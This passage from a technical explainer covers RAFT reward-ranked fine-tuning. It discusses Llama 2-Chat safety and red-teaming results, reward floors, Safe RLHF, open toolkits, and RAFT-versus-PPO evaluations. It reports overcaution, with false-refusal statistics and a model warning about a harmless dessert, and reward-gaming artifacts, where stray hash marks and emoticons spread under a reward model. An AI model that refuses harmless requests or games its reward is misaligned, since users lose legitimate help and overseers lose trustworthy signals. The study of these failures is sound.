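Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was similar to or lower than those of the other chat models tested. However, violation rate alone is not enough to compare the models. Falcon, an open model, had violations on 3.88% of prompts, compared with 4.45% for the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, but Falcon's average rating was much lower. Falcon tended to write only a sentence or two, which left little room for harm but also made its answers less useful.

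For helpfulness, people compared answers to about 4,000 other prompts. The largest Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons with the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost the rest. When the developers removed ChatGPT's system prompt, a set of general instructions placed before the conversation, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose to 44%. Since one change to the set-up made this much difference, we can't tell from the comparison which model was better. The prompts also left out coding and reasoning, and the safety ratings followed Meta's own content standards, which probably favoured Meta's model.

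Meta also had people attack successive versions of the model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of prompts that caused a violation fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour over several rounds.

None of these tests isolates the effect of rejection sampling, because the developers also fine-tuned on safe demonstrations and used PPO in the last version. The closest evidence comes from the third version, which was trained with rejection sampling but not PPO. It beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety, but Meta measured this with its own reward models, which the model had been trained to score well on.

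### When every answer is unsafe

Picking the best of K answers always selects one, even when all K are bad. If every answer to a request for a scam email contains a scam email, RAFT trains on one of them, and the model gets better at writing scam emails. If the model answers a type of request safely only 5% of the time, all the answers will be unsafe in 66% of groups with $K=8$ and in 19% of groups with $K=32$. Global ranking only partly solves this, because it keeps the top fraction of a batch even if the whole batch is bad.

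The answer RAFT keeps may not even be the least harmful. Llama 2's safety reward model picked the preferred answer 94.3% of the time when one answer was safe and the other unsafe, but only 59.9% of the time when both were unsafe.

A reward floor avoids training on such answers by discarding any that score below a fixed level and dropping the prompt if none are left. But a floor needs scores with a fixed meaning, which a reward model trained only on comparisons doesn't provide. Llama 2's safety model was different because its extra loss used labels for individual answers. A developer using RAFT with an ordinary HH-RLHF reward model would need similar labels or a separate safety classifier.

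Even then, a safety floor can miss many unsafe answers. Touvron and colleagues report that 89% of the answers scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but that this cutoff caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. Best-of-K makes the problem worse. Suppose four of eight answers are unsafe, and the helpfulness model scores all four above the safe refusals. If each has an independent 45% chance of passing the floor, there is a 91% chance that at least one passes and RAFT trains on an unsafe answer. Raising the cutoff to 0.5, which caught 90.4% of unsafe answers, lowers that chance to 33% but will also reject more safe answers.

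A cutoff that works on one set of prompts may fail on another. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter that scores prompts for harmfulness before a chat model answers them. The model answered few of the harmful requests in AdvBench over a wide range of cutoffs. The unsafe prompts in XSTest were harder to classify, and loosening the cutoff let many more of them through. The filter works on prompts and involves no training, but a developer who chose a minimum reward for RAFT using only easy cases could also pick one that fails on harder ones.

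Dropping a prompt also has a drawback, because the model most needs to improve on the prompts with no acceptable answers. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) sampled 50 answers to each of 10,813 prompts and still had to leave some prompts out. It suggests drawing more samples or using checked answers from another source, both of which RAFT allows.

Touvron and colleagues at Meta also got safe answers to adversarial prompts by putting an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of each prompt. They then fine-tuned the model on the prompt and the resulting answer, without the instruction. The instruction tended to make answers vague when the model's ordinary answer was already good, so they kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original, in effect choosing the better of the two.

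The choice among answers that pass a floor also matters. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* compared several ways to choose from the same safe answers when training with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Choosing at random gave the safest model at first, but this advantage disappeared after further fine-tuning on harmless data. Safety lasted best when the chosen answers had low perplexity, meaning the model assigned them high probability, and worst when they had high perplexity. RAFT usually trains on the model's own samples, which may help safety last, but the experiment didn't test this.

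RAFT also discards the unsafe answers it finds, whereas PPO can lower their probability directly and DPO can use them as the rejected answers in its preference pairs. RAFT only affects rejected answers indirectly, which may be enough when the safe answer is a short refusal that looks nothing like the harmful one. It is less likely to be enough when a harmful answer opens with the same warning as a safe one and then gives the dangerous instructions, as early versions of Llama 2-Chat sometimes did.

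### Needless refusals

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by refusing harmless requests. Touvron and colleagues trained six versions of Llama 2 on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding between none and all of their roughly 100,000 safety examples. More safety data greatly improved safety scores, and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

They then counted false refusals, in which the model turns down a legitimate request because of an irrelevant safety concern. On the ordinary helpfulness prompts, the rate rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. They also wrote 210 borderline prompts that are harmless but contain alarming words, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a kind of sweet. On these, the rate rose from 15% to 27%. The ordinary prompts were hardly ever close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, so the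 problem didn't show up in the average helpfulness score.

One example shows how selection could encourage it. Someone asks what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The version trained without safety data wrongly described it as a spicy Thai dish, and that answer scored 0.53 on safety and 0.18 on helpfulness. The version trained with all the safety data warned against sexual activities with a pan, and its answer scored 0.92 and 0.07. If Llama 2's rule were choosing between these two answers, it would keep the warning if Meta had tagged the prompt as a safety prompt, and the description of a Thai dish if not. Both answers are wrong, but training on the warning would teach the model to treat a harmless question as dangerous.

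Refusals are nearly always safe, so ranking answers by safety alone will favour them. A developer can reduce this problem by tagging prompts carefully, or by setting a minimum safety score and ranking the answers that meet it by helpfulness.

Another option is to teach the reward model that needless refusals are bad. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on a language model from Nvidia, describes comparison data in which the rejected answer is unsafe if the prompt is harmful and a refusal if the prompt is harmless. The developers produced these refusals by instructing a model to refuse. This data combines both aims in one set of comparisons again, but with direct examples of each failure. A reward model trained on it should be less likely to favor refusals regardless of the prompt.

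Whichever method developers use, they need to measure harmful answers and unnecessary refusals separately. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this by testing its fine-tuned models on three sets of harmful prompts, where it counts successful attacks, and three sets of harmless ones, where it counts refusals. Two of the harmless sets imitate the wording of attacks, so a model that merely reacts to suspicious phrasing will do badly on them. For training, the paper sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 adversarial harmful prompts to find the hardest prompts, and one of its training sets alternates these with harmless prompts written to look like attacks.

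### Safe RLHF's cost constraint

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) also trained two models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, but balanced the two aims differently. Annotators ranked each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labeled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

The cost model uses these labels to fix the meaning of zero. Let $C(x,y)$ be the cost of an answer, and let $s$ be $+1$ if annotators labelled it harmful and $-1$ if they labelled it harmless. In addition to the usual comparison loss, training minimises

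$$-\log\sigma\big(s\,C(x,y)\big)$$

for each answer. If a harmless answer has a cost of $-2$, this loss is about 0.13. If its cost is $+1$, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the cost down. Harmful answers therefore end up mostly above zero and harmless ones mostly below it.

Ideally, every answer the model could give would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues note that this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrain the average instead:

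$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0,$$

where $R$ is the helpfulness reward and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. In practice, training maximises $R-\lambda C$, and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it goes. When the average cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm counts for more. When the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls.

For example, suppose one answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and a safer one has a reward of 1 and a cost of $-2$. With $\lambda=0$, the totals are 3 and 1, so the harmful answer scores higher. With $\lambda=1$, they are 2 and 3, so the safer answer scores higher. A developer who uses fixed weights has to find the right value in advance, and that value can change as the model becomes safer.

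Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B for three rounds and collected new adversarial prompts starting in the second. They report that people found the final model more helpful and less harmful, and that the changing weight balanced the two aims better than fixed weights.

However, because the constraint applies to the average, it can be met even when some answers are very harmful. If nine answers have a cost of $-2$ and one has a cost of 8, the average is $-1$, which satisfies the constraint for any $d$ up to 1. A reward floor in RAFT would reject the tenth answer if the safety model recognised it as harmful. But the floor directly controls only which answers enter the training set, not how often the trained model gives harmful answers, which is what Safe RLHF is meant to limit.

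A developer using RAFT could apply part of this idea by ranking answers by $R-\lambda C$ and raising $\lambda$ between rounds if the latest model's average cost was too high. But no value of $\lambda$ would help if all K answers to a prompt were unsafe.

*Safety Game* (2025) compares a fixed threshold with an average limit for choosing a model's answers without training the model. Both methods used the same safety classifier to score candidate answers to 440 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Choosing the most helpful answer that passed the best fixed threshold gave a safe answer on 338 prompts, or 77%. The average limit gave one on 419, or 95%. Most of the difference came from answers that people judged safe but the classifier gave a 10% to 50% chance of being unsafe. On AlpacaEval, where nearly all the candidates were low-risk, the two methods gave similar results.

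The average limit gives each candidate a probability, chosen so that the expected risk stays within a budget. If risk is one minus the safety score and the budget is 0.15, the most helpful mixture of the four roast answers gives answer C about 92% of the time and answer B about 8%. This makes sense if B is a safe answer that the classifier has misjudged. But if B is harmful, a developer who built a RAFT training set this way would teach the model to give such an answer about one time in twelve.

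## How open toolkits implement it

RAFT needs little dedicated code, because text generation, reward scoring and supervised fine-tuning are all standard tasks. Open toolkits differ mainly in how much of this loop they automate.

### LMFlow

Dong and colleagues released RAFT as part of their toolkit, LMFlow. Diao, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe the toolkit in *LMFlow* as a complete pipeline, from further pretraining through SFT and reward modelling to a finished chatbot. The toolkit uses RAFT for the RLHF stage.

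In LMFlow, a single script, `run_raft_align.sh`, runs the whole loop. The user supplies a starting model, a file of prompts and a reward model, and the script generates, ranks and fine-tunes for a set number of iterations. The default example trains GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, to complete film reviews. The code's reference page, *lmflow.pipeline.raft_aligner* from LMFlow's publisher OptimalScale, lists defaults that suit this task. Answers are 16 to 48 tokens long, and global ranking, which the code calls "top", keeps the best 20% of them. The alternative, "local", keeps the best of eight answers to each prompt.

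Anyone training a chat model therefore has to change the ranking method and the response length as well as the model name. Chat calls for local ranking, for the reasons given earlier, and 48 tokens is only about 35 words.

The Hugging Face tutorial from June 2023 shows how to apply RAFT to LLaMA-7B. The user gets the weights from Meta, runs SFT on HH-RLHF, and then runs the RAFT script on the resulting model. Each of the 20 iterations generates 8,192 answers, keeps one in eight, and trains on those 1,024.

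LMFlow also has a LoRA version of its SFT script, and the tutorial uses LoRA by default for the reward model. Its developer found that full training took much longer and didn't produce a clearly better reward model. A LoRA run saves only the small added matrices, so the user has to merge them into the original weights before the RAFT script can load the reward model.

### Errors in the tutorial's training runs

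In the tutorial's first RAFT run, the reward rose without interruption from about 2.7 to 3.4, but the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.39 to 0.22. That drop was much larger than the developer expected and led them to read the samples. Stray hash marks appeared in about 3% of the starting model's answers and in half of the answers by the end of training.

The hash marks probably came from the tutorial's conversation format. Each turn begins with a label that starts with three hash marks, and the SFT data store a whole conversation as one piece of text. A model trained on such text can learn to write the labels and the user's lines as well as the assistant's. The SFT model tended to finish its answer, invent the user's next message and then reply to it.

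According to the tutorial, the problem grew because the reward model couldn't detect the hash marks, but that doesn't fully explain the growth. If the reward model had ignored the marks, about 3% of the selected answers would have contained them, the same share as before selection. Either the reward model slightly favoured those answers, perhaps for another feature they shared, or fine-tuning itself made the marks more common.

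For the second run, the developer gave a low reward to any answer with extra hash marks. The script also saved each iteration's training answers for the developer to read. The resulting model did well on both reward and diversity.

The tutorial's cleaning function can mistake an invented user message for the assistant's answer. It splits the text wherever a new user turn begins, discards empty pieces and keeps the first one left. This works if the model answers and then invents a user message. But if the model skips the answer and starts with the user's label, the first piece is empty, so the function keeps the invented message. If the reward model scores it well, RAFT will train on it. The function should instead reject any output whose first piece is empty.

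TRL's PPO needed the same cleaning and some further work. The developer edited TRL's source code to print the KL estimates and dealt with an error that stopped training when an answer was very short. The emoticon problem described earlier began only after the developer penalised hash marks in the PPO model's answers, and when one emoticon was penalised, another appeared.

The developer found that TRL's default settings worked quite well and that carefully tuning the learning rate and similar settings brought little improvement. The main exception was the KL coefficient. The tutorial therefore supports the claim that RAFT was easier to get running in 2023, but most of the extra work with PPO came from the KL coefficient and from handling the text.

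### Is LMFlow's version still maintained?

OptimalScale's documentation for LMFlow still covers RAFT. Its *Examples* page listed a RAFT guide in November 2025, and in March 2026 a reference page described RAFT's settings alongside those for DPO and iterative DPO.

However, LMFlow's developers seem to have moved on to other features. Ecosyste.ms' *LMFlow*, a copy of the project's front page, has news items up to March 2025, but RAFT appears only in one from April 2023 and in the list of papers to cite. The supported features include memory-saving methods, long contexts and custom optimisers, but not RAFT.

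This suggests that the RAFT code is still available but nobody is actively developing it. The function's reference page doesn't show whether anyone has recently tested it with current models. LMFlow is still useful for seeing how the original loop worked, but a developer starting a new project should expect to fix some of the code.

### The RLHFlow repository

RLHFlow, an open-source project for RLHF, later published an official implementation in a repository also named *RAFT*. Instead of running the loop in one program, it splits the work into separate steps that pass files to one another. As of November 2024, one round worked like this:

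1. Eight copies of a generation script run in parallel, one on each GPU. Each copy takes an eighth of the prompts, uses vLLM to sample four answers to each prompt at temperature 1.0, and writes them to its own file.
2. A second script merges the eight files.
3. A scoring script adds the reward model's score to every answer and writes a new file.
4. A selection script keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and saves the results as a dataset.
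5. Axolotl, a general tool for fine-tuning, trains the model on that dataset.

Keeping the steps separate has practical benefits. Generation and training depend on different versions of the same libraries, so the repository recommends a separate software environment for each. The user can also read or edit the files between steps, and can rerun scoring if it fails without generating new answers.

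The drawback is that the user has to start the next round manually, by pointing the generation script at the newly trained model and supplying new prompts. RLHFlow provides prompt sets for this, including one in three parts of 20,000 prompts each. With four answers per prompt, each part yields 80,000 answers, of which 20,000 go into training.

The example commands also use mismatched filenames. The merging step writes `gen_data.json`, but the scoring step looks for `gen_data.jsonl`, so the user has to change one of the names. The repository's other generation method, which sends prompts to a running vLLM server, writes `gen_data.jsonl`.

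More importantly, the example samples answers from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but trains Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google. Anyone who changed only the file name in the commands would be training one model on another's answers. RAFT allows this, but for the usual loop the user has to specify the same model for both sampling and training.

Other mistakes might not produce an error message. A separate setting for the number of GPUs determines what share of the prompts each copy of the generation script takes. If a user with four GPUs runs only four of the eight commands but leaves this setting at eight, those copies will answer only half of the prompts. The merging step is set up to read eight files, so if four are left over from an earlier round, it could mix answers from an old policy into the new data. Using a new folder for every round and counting the prompts before training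 would catch both problems.

The repository also specifies an old version of vLLM, 0.5.4, whereas OpenRLHF recommended 0.29.0 in October 2026. Newer language models often need a newer version of vLLM, and updating it may mean updating several other libraries.

### OpenRLHF

A copy of the OpenRLHF front page from late 2025 lists "Support for Rejection Sampling" next to iterative DPO, but by May 2026 the page no longer mentioned rejection sampling. The page for version 0.11.2, which OpenRLHF offered in October 2026, lists PPO, REINFORCE++, GRPO, RLOO and some variants, along with scripts for SFT, DPO and reward modelling. The library's settings guide, *Common CLI Options*, likewise refers readers to SFT, reward modelling, DPO and reinforcement learning.

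The developers no longer present the rejection-sampling script as a supported method, though they may not have deleted it. An old copy probably wouldn't run. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* warns that version 0.10.2 no longer accepts the old option names, including the one that chose the starting model.

A developer could still build RAFT from OpenRLHF's parts. vLLM can generate several answers to each prompt, and OpenRLHF can run a reward model as a server to score them. The developer would only have to write a short script that picks the best answer to each prompt and saves the pairs to a file, which OpenRLHF's SFT program can then train on. This route also allows LoRA, which the library's vLLM-based reinforcement-learning trainer did not support as of July 2026.

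A reinforcement-learning trainer that subtracts the group's average reward doesn't implement RAFT, even with a custom reward of 1 for the best answer in each group and 0 for the rest. With eight answers, the average is 0.125, so the best answer gets a weight of 0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125, before any further scaling. Training then makes the seven rejected answers less likely, whereas RAFT would exclude them.

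OpenRLHF's "dynamic filtering" option also differs from RAFT. It samples several answers to each prompt and drops those outside a score range the user chooses, whereas RAFT keeps only the best answer. The reinforcement-learning algorithm still weights the answers that remain.

### Support in other libraries

Newer libraries still add RAFT. AlignTune offers it as one of its algorithms and can run it on top of TRL. Hugging Face's *aligntune-testrun-RAFT* (2026) is the page for a model trained with AlignTune in August 2026, starting from a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. As its name suggests, this was a test run, so it shows that the option exists but not that it produces a good chat model. Xiong and colleagues ran their RAFT++ experiments on verl, another open library for reinforcement learning.

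The table compares the three toolkits with the most detailed documentation.

| Library | What it provides | Ranking rule | Inference engine | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMFlow | Full loop in one script | Global or local | The model in training, without a separate engine | Still in the documentation, but not among the listed features |
| RLHFlow's RAFT | One round, which the user repeats | Local, with four answers per prompt in the example | vLLM | Instructions from 2024 specify old software |
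| OpenRLHF | Reward server and SFT program, but no listed RAFT loop | None, though it can filter by score | vLLM | Active, but no longer lists rejection sampling |

### Supplying a reward model

All three toolkits need a reward model before RAFT can start. By default, LMFlow's script downloads a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. This is convenient for repeating the tutorial, but there is little reason to trust the model's scores on other kinds of prompts. A user who chooses an ordinary text classifier instead may need to change the function that reads its scores.

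Users who train their own reward model should run SFT first. The tutorial's LLaMA-7B reward model was right on 79.5% of test comparisons with SFT and 71.6% without it. These seem to be single runs, but the gap is large.

LMFlow's training file for the reward model puts the HH-RLHF test pairs after the training pairs, and the script holds back the last 10% of the file for testing. The tutorial warns users not to hold back more than 15%, because the model would then be tested on conversations it had already seen during SFT. But by the tutorial's figures, the test pairs make up only about 10% of the file, so holding back 15% would add roughly 6,000 training pairs to the test and could make the reward model look more accurate than it is.

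The reward-modelling script in the LMFlow documentation drops any pair in which either text is longer than 512 tokens. The 2023 chat experiments stayed within that limit, but a user who raises the limit on answers to 1,000 tokens will rely on scores for texts longer than any in the reward model's training data.

### Matching chat templates

Before a chat model receives a conversation, software joins the messages into one text and adds markers that show where each turn starts and who is speaking. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* explains that the chat template, which does this formatting, is a small piece of code stored with the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The markers differ between model families.

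RAFT may involve several chat templates, since the model that generates the answers, the reward model and the model being trained can each have their own. In the RLHFlow example, a Llama model generates the answers and a Gemma model is trained on them. If the files contained text already formatted for Llama, Gemma would learn to produce Llama's markers as if they were ordinary words. Saving the plain messages and formatting them with each model's own template is safer. OpenRLHF and LMFlow both have settings for this, but the user has to turn them on or choose the right template.

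A wrong chat template might not stop the program, because the reward model will still score a badly formatted conversation and RAFT will still pick the highest-scoring response. Before training, a user can print a few examples exactly as each model receives them and check that the reward model scores a good answer clearly higher than an obviously bad one.

### Truncated and duplicate answers

Every generation script sets a maximum length, and some answers reach it before they are finished. An unfinished answer can still earn a high score, particularly if the reward model scores detailed answers higher. If the training software then adds an end-of-answer marker, the model learns to stop mid-sentence; otherwise, the model gets no example of how to finish.

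OpenRLHF can penalise unfinished answers in reinforcement learning by multiplying their reward by a number between 0 and 1, or by replacing it with a fixed value such as −0.5. Neither method is safe for RAFT with an ordinary preference reward model, whose scores are often negative. Multiplying −2 by 0.5 gives −1, which moves the unfinished answer up the ranking. A fixed value can do the same. In the earlier example, the four answers to prompt B scored −2.0, −2.6, −1.1 and −3.0. If the worst of them was unfinished and received −0.5, local ranking would select it.

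For RAFT, removing unfinished answers before ranking is simpler. If no answer to a prompt is complete, the user can drop the prompt or sample again with a higher length limit. Dropping many prompts would bias the training set towards questions with short answers, so the dropped prompts are worth counting.

Duplicate answers leave RAFT with fewer candidates to choose from. If five of eight answers to a prompt are identical, RAFT is choosing among four. If all eight are identical, it trains the model to repeat what it already says, which is most likely with short factual questions. Removing prompts whose answers are all identical saves some training time, though keeping a few may help the model retain answers that are already good.

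Global ranking can also put several copies of one high-scoring answer into the training set. So can mixing in the best answers from earlier rounds, as Meta did for Llama 2-Chat. To find duplicates, it is better to compare both the prompt and the answer than the answer alone, since "Yes" may be the right reply to many questions.

### Support in code and evidence of use

LMFlow supports RAFT, but that doesn't mean anyone has used RAFT in it to train an important model. Diao and colleagues report that LMFlow helped to train AstroLLaMA-Chat, an astronomy model, and MarineGPT, a marine science model, but they present both as examples of fine-tuning for a specialist field, not of RAFT. They describe Robin, the chat models they released themselves, only as instruction-tuned, meaning trained with SFT on instructions and answers.

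OpenRLHF's front page lists ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and other organisations as users, but not which algorithms they use. The library focuses mainly on reinforcement learning, so the list is weak evidence that they use rejection sampling.

Meta's Llama 2-Chat models are a much clearer case, because Touvron and colleagues document the rounds of rejection sampling used to train them. But Meta also relied on a steady supply of new human comparisons, which none of these toolkits can provide.

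## How the original chat models were judged

Most of the evidence on how well RAFT trains chat models comes from one HH-RLHF experiment in the journal version of *RAFT*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023. The only improvements claimed in the abstract are in reward and "other automated metrics", but for the paper, GPT-4 and seven people also compared RAFT's answers with PPO's.

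### Reward, perplexity and diversity

RAFT and PPO both started from the same LLaMA-7B model after SFT and trained against the same 3B reward model. Dong and colleagues then had each model answer 4,608 held-out prompts at a temperature of 0.7, with at most 128 new tokens per answer. The table below compares RAFT with $K=32$ and PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1. The first two rows give the scores of the answers that came with the dataset.

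| Source of answers | Reward | Perplexity | Distinct words per 100 | Share of distinct word pairs | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, rejected | 0.156 | – | 62.3 | 0.284 | 144.3 |
| HH-RLHF, preferred | 1.873 | – | 62.4 | 0.282 | 154.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.435 | 4.781 | 57.9 | 0.258 | 119.9 |
| After SFT | 0.772 | 3.781 | 59.7 | 0.250 | 145.4 |
| PPO | 2.077 | 4.156 | 59.7 | 0.262 | 127.8 |
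| RAFT | 2.294 | 4.031 | 61.1 | 0.258 | 156.2 |

RAFT's average reward is 0.217 higher than PPO's. If every pair of answers differed by that amount, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that people prefer RAFT's answer about 55% of the time. The same calculation gives 82% for RAFT against the SFT model. These percentages are rough because the reward model's predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated. Dong and colleagues found them too low at the bottom of the range and too high at the top.

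Chance variation in the sampled answers probably doesn't explain the gap. In the revision of the paper, which used fewer test prompts and a different reward model, the average reward varied by less than 0.03 across eight random seeds. But that figure doesn't cover differences between training runs, and a second PPO run could have reached a different average reward.

The reward model scored answers from both RAFT and PPO higher than the answers people had preferred in the dataset. This doesn't mean that they were better answers, because both methods had trained against that same reward model. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra list as one of RLHF's assumptions that a reward model captures human preferences, and scores from the same reward model can't test that. The results on held-out prompts do show that the gain in reward carries over to questions the chat model hadn't trained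 on.

The size of RAFT's lead also depends on which runs we compare.

| Run | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 |
| RAFT, $K=8$, temperature 0.7 | 2.198 | 3.921 |
| RAFT, $K=8$, temperature 0.85 | 2.180 | 3.953 |
| RAFT, $K=8$, temperature 1.0 | 2.143 | 3.921 |
| RAFT, $K=16$, temperature 0.85 | 2.251 | 3.953 |
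| RAFT, $K=32$, temperature 0.85 | 2.329 | 3.953 |
| RAFT, $K=32$, temperature 1.0 | 2.294 | 4.031 |

With the weaker KL penalty, PPO earned slightly more reward than RAFT did with $K=8$ at temperature 1.0. RAFT's clear lead in reward therefore came partly from sampling 16 or 32 answers per prompt. Its lead in perplexity was more consistent, since every RAFT run had lower perplexity than both PPO runs.

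The main table doesn't show RAFT's best run for either reward or perplexity. With $K=32$, a temperature of 0.85 gave a higher reward and lower perplexity than 1.0, but the answers were less varied, with 58.9 distinct words per 100 instead of 61.1.

Dong and colleagues measured perplexity on about 6,000 preferred answers from the held-out data. A perplexity of 4 means the model typically gives the next token a probability of one in four. The typical probability was 26.4% after SFT, 24.8% after RAFT and 24.1% after PPO. SFT had lowered LLaMA's perplexity by exactly 1 point. RAFT reversed a quarter of that drop, and PPO reversed three-eighths.

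A small rise in perplexity isn't necessarily a bad sign. The SFT model had trained on preferred answers from the same dataset, so it had an advantage in predicting more of them. A model that learned to write better answers than those in the dataset would also predict the dataset's answers less well. Perplexity is more useful for catching serious damage to a model's language than for ranking two models this close.

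The two diversity measures rank RAFT and PPO differently. The share of distinct word pairs tends to fall as the amount of text grows, because common pairs repeat, and this lowers the score of the method with longer answers. The number of distinct words per 100 avoids this problem because it is calculated on segments of fixed length. RAFT scored higher than PPO and the SFT model on that measure. But diversity is a weak indicator of quality. In the first two rows of the main table, the answers that people rejected were as varied as the ones they preferred.

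### How much longer were RAFT's answers?

RAFT's average length in the main table is 156, but no answer could exceed 128 new tokens. The table's lengths must therefore include something besides the answer, most likely the prompt.

All the models answered the same prompts, so the 28-token difference between RAFT and PPO would then come entirely from the answers. RAFT's answers could have averaged at most 128 tokens, which leaves at most about 100 for PPO's. RAFT's answers were therefore at least 28% longer than PPO's, rather than the 22% calculated from the raw figures.

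The published samples show the same pattern. *RAFT* prints each model's answers to seven prompts. The RAFT model's answers average 47 words, about 32% longer than the PPO model's average of 36.

### Comparisons by GPT-4 and by people

Dong and colleagues also directly compared the models' answers to 100 prompts, because reward, perplexity and diversity don't measure whether anyone would prefer RAFT's answers. The judges were the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023 and seven people, who saw the answers in shuffled order without knowing which model had written them.

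| RAFT against | Judge | RAFT won | RAFT lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | GPT-4 | 65 | 32 | 3 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | People | 66 | 14 | 20 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | GPT-4 | 69 | 28 | 3 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | People | 44 | 32 | 24 |

A language model that judges two answers may favour the one it reads first. The prompt for GPT-4 included an instruction to ignore the order, but an instruction can't guarantee this, so the judge also has to see each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer. If RAFT's answer always came first, RAFT would win all 100 comparisons. If the judge saw every pair in both orders, each method would win once on every prompt. Evaluators usually count a split verdict as a tie, so a model wins only when the judge prefers its answer in both orders.

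RAFT won more often than it lost in all four comparisons, but the human result of 44 to 32 is close enough to need a statistical test. A sign test drops the 24 ties and asks how often a fair coin, tossed 76 times, would give a result at least as uneven as this one:

$$2\sum_{i=44}^{76}\binom{76}{i}\left(\frac12\right)^{76}\approx 0.21.$$

The factor of 2 accounts for the equally surprising result of 44 to 32 in PPO's favour. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 21% of the time, so the result could be due to chance. RAFT would have needed to win at least 48 of the 76 decided comparisons to get below the conventional 5% level. The data are consistent with a true win rate for RAFT of about 47% to 69%.

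The other three results are much less likely to be due to chance. By the same test, the figure is about 0.1% for 65 to 32, under 0.01% for 69 to 28, and less than one in a million for 66 to 14. All of these figures describe particular trained models, so they don't show how often a new RAFT run would beat a new PPO run.

Human and GPT-4 ratings also differed on which PPO model was better. Excluding ties, human raters preferred RAFT's answer 83% of the time against the first PPO model but only 58% against the second, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance. GPT-4's preference for RAFT rose slightly, from 67% to 71%. The reward model's scores, like the human ratings, favored the second PPO model.

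It therefore matters which PPO model RAFT is compared with. The main results table uses the one with a KL coefficient of 0.1, which RAFT beat much more easily in human evaluation. The evidence that RAFT is better than the other PPO model comes largely from GPT-4's judgments.

### Length and the judges

RAFT's longer answers may have helped it in these comparisons. The prompt for GPT-4 lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, but also includes an instruction to ignore length. These are hard to reconcile because longer answers usually contain more detail, so GPT-4 could have followed the prompt as well as possible and still preferred the longer answer most of the time.

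People may also prefer longer answers. The preferred answers in HH-RLHF are about 10 tokens longer on average than the rejected ones, so the reward model could have learned this preference too.

Length clearly doesn't fully explain the reward scores, however. PPO's answers were shorter than the SFT model's, and shorter even than the rejected answers in the dataset, but PPO's reward was 1.3 points higher than the SFT model's. The win counts don't show how much of RAFT's lead over PPO came from length. If RAFT still won most of the pairs where the two answers were about equally long, or where its own was shorter, length would be a poor explanation for that lead.

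### Other limits of the comparison

The held-out set of 4,608 test prompts was also used in the reward modelling. The reward model may therefore judge answers to these prompts more accurately than answers to new ones, which would make the test rewards look more trustworthy than they are. The same reward model scored both RAFT and PPO, so this affects the absolute scores more than the difference between the two methods.

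PPO could also have been at a disadvantage because it used LoRA, while RAFT updated all the weights. LoRA reduced RAFT's reward only slightly in the revision's experiment, but PPO's updates are noisier, so limiting which weights can change might affect it more.

The evaluation had no separate safety score, which is its most important gap because the dataset is about both helpful and harmless answers. RAFT's score of 2.294 could reflect more useful answers, safer ones or some of both. GPT-4's list of criteria didn't include harm, so a model that became more detailed and slightly less safe could have won most of these comparisons.

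### Reading the sample answers

The seven sets of sample answers are too few to rank the models, but they give some idea of what the scores mean. The clearest difference is between the SFT model and the other two. Two of the SFT model's seven answers stop mid-sentence, and three more are mainly questions or requests for more information. The RAFT and PPO models finish all their answers, and only one of PPO's is a question back to the user.

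The differences between RAFT and PPO are less clear. In one conversation, someone asks an assistant how to take things from a store without paying. When asked whether they mean breaking the law, they say they need things they can't afford and ask how to get them. The PPO model's reply suggests asking friends or family for help, or looking for a discount. The RAFT model's reply strongly discourages stealing, describes it as illegal, and recommends getting a loan or finding a way to earn money.

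Neither answer helps with theft. Someone judging for harmlessness might prefer RAFT's because it directly addresses the original question about stealing. Someone judging for helpfulness might prefer PPO's, since the last message asks how to get things legally or otherwise, and a loan could make life harder for someone already short of money.

Another user hates their job and asks whether it is necessary to give two weeks' notice. The RAFT answer recommends giving as much notice as possible in 51 words, and the PPO answer says in 38 that notice is customary and polite. Neither quite says whether it is necessary. The original LLaMA model, which had the lowest reward of all, does so in 12 words, calling two weeks "a recommendation" and adding that the user can leave at any time. Whether that is true depends on the user's contract and country.

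Longer answers could also be repetitive. When asked whether being a firefighter is a good thing, the RAFT model gave an answer that began and ended with almost the same statement that it is, with some reasons in between. Its answer about building a greenhouse mentioned twice that the structure must be strong but never mentioned glass or sunlight. PPO's answer was almost exactly as long and covered both.

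### Earlier dialogue tests

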